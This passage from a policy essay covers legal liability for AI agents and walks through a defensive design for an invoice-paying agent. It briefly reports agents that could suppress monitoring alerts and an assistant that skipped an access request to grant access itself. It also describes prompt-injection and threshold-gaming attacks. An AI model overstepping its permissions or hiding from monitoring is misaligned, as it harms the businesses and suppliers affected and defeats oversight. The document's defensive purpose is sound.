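Compulsory insurance would still miss many of the people who most need it. Someone who runs a free AI agent under a false name is unlikely to buy a policy, so victims in Shambaugh's position would need a public fund, like those some countries have for accidents caused by uninsured drivers.

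### Innovation, open models and criminal intent

Opponents of new liability argue that it would slow American companies down. At Hawley's Senate hearing on 30 September, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, warned against falling behind China, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation. Blycha and colleagues object more specifically that strict liability will discourage companies from using agents at all if they cannot practically manage or insure the risk.

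The insurance objection is serious, as the example of the shared flaw shows, and it supports a cap on liability for catastrophes, but it doesn't support leaving the costs with the victims. If a laboratory can run tests that damage other people's systems without paying for the damage, those people are subsidising its research. Hawley's position has also drawn support from people who rarely agree. The New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, have both endorsed the idea that AI companies are liable.

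Liability has a less familiar drawback: it can penalize companies for being open. OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the attack, which it now cites in its defence. But outsiders also learned from the report that OpenAI had switched off its classifiers, and LASST uses that fact against the company. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). A competitor's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. Mandatory reporting would weaken that incentive, because a company could no longer protect itself by staying silent.

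Open models raise a different problem, since anyone can copy and alter them. Keith's panellists said liability becomes harder to establish when several parties have modified a model. Under the American bill, the developer of an open model might have reason to know that it can hack, because most models that write good code can do some hacking. The developer might release the model with reasonable safeguards, and a stranger might remove them a week later.

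The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and it treats a company that substantially modifies a product as the producer of the new version. The volunteers who write OpenClaw's code would probably be exempt, while Xiaomi, which sells products built on it, would not. Congress could make the same distinction and judge developers of open models on the safeguards they supplied at release.

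The objection about criminal intent is the strongest of the three. Participants in Keith's panel warned against assuming that a developer had a criminal state of mind just because its agent did something unlawful. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that criminal law has a place but the need to prove intent would limit it. He preferred civil claims and asked Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

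Criminal law sometimes punishes recklessness, which means ignoring a known risk. The bill's clause on developers would go further, because "had reason to know" can describe someone who never thought about the risk. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison, which is a harsh penalty for an oversight. A fairer version would make careless developers pay for the damage and reserve prosecution for people who were told that their agents had escaped and let them continue.

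## A worked example: deploying an agent that pays invoices

Laws and contracts divide a loss after it happens, but a deployer can limit its size beforehand. This example uses an imaginary software company with 80 employees, and all its figures are illustrative. Suppliers email their invoices, and a finance clerk checks each one and pays it by bank transfer. The owner wants an agent to do this work.

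### Whether the company needs an agent

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations to consider every way of handling repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. Forty suppliers that bill weekly send about 173 invoices a month, but would send only 40 if they billed monthly. The bank can pay rent and other fixed charges by standing order. A model is useful for the remaining invoices, which arrive in many formats and describe the work in the supplier's own words. Suppose there are 1,000 of these a month.

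The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Sending money to outsiders doesn't clearly qualify. They describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's financial systems, email and contracts. In their example, an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access and approves payments without triggering an alert. Because the payments come from a trusted agent, the records look normal and the organisation is slow to notice.

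Reading an invoice is much closer to the low-risk work the agencies have in mind. The company can therefore have the model read invoices while ordinary software pays them under rules the model can't change. But the model still supplies the amount, so a cautious owner could reasonably conclude that the advice rules out any payment without a person's approval.

### What the agent may touch

The company divides the job among three programs:

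- The reader contains the model. It sees one mailbox that receives only invoices, and it can't send email or reach the bank.
- The checker is ordinary software that compares the reader's output with the company's orders and its list of approved suppliers.
- The payer, also ordinary software, holds the bank credential and accepts instructions only from the checker.

This applies least privilege and separates duties, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, so the program that interprets an invoice can't also pay it.

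OpenAI advises developers to extract only specific, structured fields from outside text. Here the reader can report only a supplier number, an invoice number, a currency, an amount and a due date. If a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice to pay a new account, it has no effect, because the reader has no field for an account number and the payer uses the account on the supplier list. A hidden instruction could still make the reader report $4,800 instead of $480. OpenAI acknowledges that structured fields reduce the risk but don't remove it, so the checker should hold any invoice that exceeds its order or is far above what the supplier usually charges.

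### What it must never do

The agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules, backed by limits that the agent can't override. The owner writes five:

- Never add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details.
- Never pay the same invoice twice.
- Never approve a payment, or decide which payments need approval.
- Never change its own limits or permissions.
- Never alter or delete records.

The other programs have to enforce these rules, because a model may ignore its instructions. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned a deadline, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly. The invoice agent should have no credential that works on the supplier list or at the bank, so that a similar attempt would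 fail.

If the bank makes a transfer but its confirmation gets lost, a program that tries again will pay twice. The article also suggests a way to prevent this: the payer accepts each combination of supplier and invoice number only once, so a second attempt returns the reference of the first payment and moves no money.

Each approval should cover one payment, for one amount, to one account. The clerk should approve it using something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint. The operator should decide when approval is necessary, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise. Otherwise an agent that misread an invoice would also decide whether anyone checks it.

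### How many payments to review

Suppose the agent pays 0.5% of the 1,000 invoices wrongly, which is five errors a month. A clerk who spends three minutes on each invoice would need 50 hours to review them all. If the clerk reviews only payments above $5,000, and these make up 10% of the invoices, the review takes five hours. If errors fall evenly across all payments, 4.5 of the five errors go unreviewed on average. Each unreviewed error can cost at most $5,000, so the company can expect to lose at most $22,500 a month before it recovers anything.

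The threshold has to apply to the amount the payer is about to send, not the amount on the invoice, so that if the reader misreads $900 as $9,000, the payment goes to the clerk.

The $22,500 is a limit on the average monthly loss, and some months could be worse. In about one month in 12, chance alone would produce eight or more unreviewed errors, and eight could cost up to $40,000. The $22,500 limit also assumes that the clerk catches every error among the large payments. If those errors average $8,000 and the clerk catches none, they add another $4,000 a month.

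Most errors on small payments will cost far less than $5,000. Reviewing the other 900 invoices would take 45 hours, or $1,800 a month if the clerk costs $40 an hour. That is $400 for each of the 4.5 errors it could prevent, so the extra review is worthwhile only if the average error costs more than that. If small payments average $300 and an error loses the whole payment, the company saves money by not reviewing them.

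### A fraudster who knows the threshold

That conclusion holds only if the errors are accidents. A fraudster could learn the threshold from a former employee, or by noticing that a bill for $5,200 takes longer to clear than one for $4,800. Twenty false invoices for $4,900 each come to $98,000, more than four times the expected monthly maximum, and none of them reaches the clerk. If the company lowers the threshold to $2,000, the fraudster can send more invoices for $1,900.

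Other rules make the threshold less useful to a fraudster. Any payment to a new supplier or a changed bank account should go to the clerk whatever its size, and the clerk should phone the supplier on a number the company already has. This stops most false invoices, but not if the fraudster works for an approved supplier or has broken into its email. The checker should also total each supplier's payments for the month, so that splitting one bill into several still triggers a review.

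Reviewing a random 5% of the small payments also helps. That is 45 invoices, which take two and a quarter hours to review. The sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20 false invoices (1 − 0.95^20).

The company also needs a daily limit for attacks that get past all these checks. At $300 each, the 900 small payments total $270,000 a month, or $13,500 on each of 20 working days, so the bank could refuse to send more than $15,000 a day in unreviewed payments. That would allow at most three of the 20 false invoices to be paid in a day, when all 20 could otherwise be paid in one afternoon. Genuine invoices would also start to queue behind them, which the clerk would probably notice. The limit has to be outside the model because a hijacked model can ignore an instruction but can't change a setting at the bank.

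A daily limit slows a theft but doesn't cap its total. A fraudster who took $1,000 a day would stay under the limit and have $20,000 by the end of the month. To find this kind of theft, the clerk would have to compare payments with what suppliers delivered.

### What to test

The company can run the reader on last year's invoices and compare the results with what the clerk paid. If the agent makes no errors on 100 invoices, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or 30 errors a month. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.5%, the company needs to test about 600 invoices and find no errors.

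Old invoices contain few attacks, so testers should write hostile ones. These should include invoices with look-alike sender addresses, hidden instructions or totals in the wrong currency, and repeated bills with new dates. Testers can find more ideas in NIST's (2026) draft catalogue of attacks on agents. The model developer's score on prompt injection can't replace these tests, because it doesn't cover this company's software.

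The company should test the limits separately from the model. A tester can tell the payer to send $15,001 in a day, to pay an unlisted account, and to accept an approval without a fingerprint, then check that it refuses each time. Tests of the model are harder to interpret. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that small changes in wording can affect the results of agent evaluations, and that agents may behave differently during a test. The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, because the old results may no longer apply.

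### Releasing it in stages

The agencies recommend giving an agent more access and autonomy in phases, and reducing both after failures. The owner plans four stages.

| Stage | What the agent system does | What the clerk does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads invoices but pays nothing | Pays as before and compares the results | At most five errors in 1,000 invoices |
| 2 | Prepares payments | Approves every payment | The same, with no wrong account prepared |
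| 3 | Pays known suppliers up to $500 each, and $3,000 a day in total | Approves the rest | Three months without an unrecovered loss |
| 4 | Pays known suppliers up to $5,000 each, and $15,000 a day in total | Approves the rest and samples 5% of small payments | None; a payment to a wrong account sends the system back to stage 2 |

An agent with a true error rate of 1%, twice the 0.5% target, would pass the first stage only about 7% of the time, but an agent exactly at the target would fail it nearly 40% of the time. If the agent fails, the company can run another month, since delaying a good agent that long does little harm. It can judge both months together so that a bad agent doesn't pass simply by trying again.

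### What to log, and who can stop it

For each payment, the log should hold the original email, the fields the reader extracted, the result of each check, the model version, the bank's reference, and the name of anyone who approved the payment and what they saw. Scattered records make it hard to find which component caused an error, so the company should file everything under one number per invoice.

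The agent should also sign in under its own identity, as NIST recommends, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. If it signed in as the clerk, the log would show the clerk paying the fraudster.

Anyone in the finance team should be able to stop the payer without asking permission, but only the owner should be able to restart it. People may still react too slowly, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned of this. To allow more time, the company can hold each payment until the next working day, and the clerk can cancel it while it is in the queue. Many invoices allow weeks for payment, so the delay does little harm.

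The owner can base the incident plan partly on *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), ten voluntary practices from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. ("Super intelligence" is now the federal government's official term for AI.) The practices are mainly for laboratories, but the agencies write that they may also apply to deployers and give unauthorised financial transactions as an example of an incident.

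Their definition excludes actions that an agent takes because of a prompt injection, since someone did instruct it. This distinction is of little use to the invoice company. In the first hour, nobody will know whether the agent misread an invoice or followed a hidden instruction, and the money is missing either way. The company needs one plan for both:

1. Stop the payer and withdraw its bank credential.
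2. Ask the bank to recall the money.
3. Copy the log.
4. Check every payment since the last one known to be correct.
5. Tell the affected suppliers the same day.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills. The owner could plant a false payment on an ordinary working day and time how long the staff take to stop the paying agent and reach the right person at the bank. The agencies' practices also cover near misses, which here would include a false bank account that the clerk catches in time. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should confirm that their logs, monitors and shutdown controls work before restarting an agent, and that senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk. Here the senior leader is the owner, who also benefits from the savings, so the clerk should be able to record an objection.

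### What the company owes its suppliers

The arithmetic includes only the company's losses. If the agent holds back a genuine invoice, the company loses nothing, but a freelancer may not be able to pay the rent. If it wrongly holds 2% of invoices, 20 a month go unpaid until someone notices.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and couldn't reverse the change. That customer had never agreed to deal with an agent, and neither have the company's suppliers. A small supplier that depends on the company's business can't easily object.

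The company should tell suppliers about the agent before stage 1, when the model first reads their emails. The notice should name the model developer that will process their invoices and give the phone number of a person who can correct a mistake. It should say that the company never accepts new bank details by email alone, but it shouldn't reveal the threshold. A person should look at every held invoice within two working days. If money meant for a supplier goes to a fraudster, the company should still pay the supplier, whether or not it recovers the first payment.

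Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the American guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This criticism is partly unfair, because NIST, NSA and CISA do tell organisations to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel where outsiders can report incidents. But these practices are voluntary and addressed to the organisation running the agent, so an affected supplier has to rely on the company choosing to follow them.

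### What it owes the clerk

With half an error a month among the 100 large payments, the clerk will see a real error only about every two months, so approval fatigue is likely. To test the review, the owner can add a few false invoices each month, after telling the clerk that this will happen. If the clerk misses half of them, the review is about half as effective as the arithmetic assumed, and the owner should change the screen, the workload or the threshold before blaming the clerk.

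The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly. A fair written rule would make the clerk responsible for approving a payment whose fault was plain on the screen, and the owner responsible for the threshold, the limits and every payment that nobody reviewed. Making the clerk responsible for everything would be clear but unfair. The clerk also needs at least seven and a quarter hours a month free of other work (five for the large payments and the rest for the random sample), training in invoice fraud, and the authority to hold a payment even when the owner wants it sent.

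The agent may also replace part of the clerk's job. The owner should say before stage 1 what will happen to the clerk's hours, especially because the company relies on the clerk to compare the agent's results honestly.

### When to refuse

Before stage 3, the owner should know the most the company could lose in small payments before somebody notices. The daily limit keeps this loss to about $15,000 if the clerk checks the payments every day, or $30,000 if nobody checks for two days. If the first real check comes at the end of the month, the loss could reach $300,000, which could leave a company of this size unable to pay its staff.

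A separate account with no overdraft limits losses more reliably than the daily limit does. If a person reviews the latest payments every second working day and then tops the account up to $30,000, the payer can't lose more than that between checks, even if the daily limit fails. This works only if the bank doesn't let the payer draw on any other account.

The owner should not let the agent pay invoices if the bank offers neither limits nor a separate account, or if the agent product works only with full access to the company's main account. The owner should also refuse if nobody is available to stop the agent, or if the company couldn't afford to pay suppliers again after a theft. A low average loss from accidental errors, about $1,350 a month (4.5 errors of $300 each), doesn't justify a small chance of closing the company, because employees and suppliers would bear much of that loss without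 having had any say.

If the company decides not to let the agent pay invoices on its own, it could stay at stage 2, where the agent prepares payments and the clerk approves each one. The clerk would still spend 50 hours a month on review and would probably miss some errors, but no money would leave without a person's approval. If checking the agent's work takes as long as entering the invoices by hand, the company should drop the agent and ask its suppliers to bill monthly.
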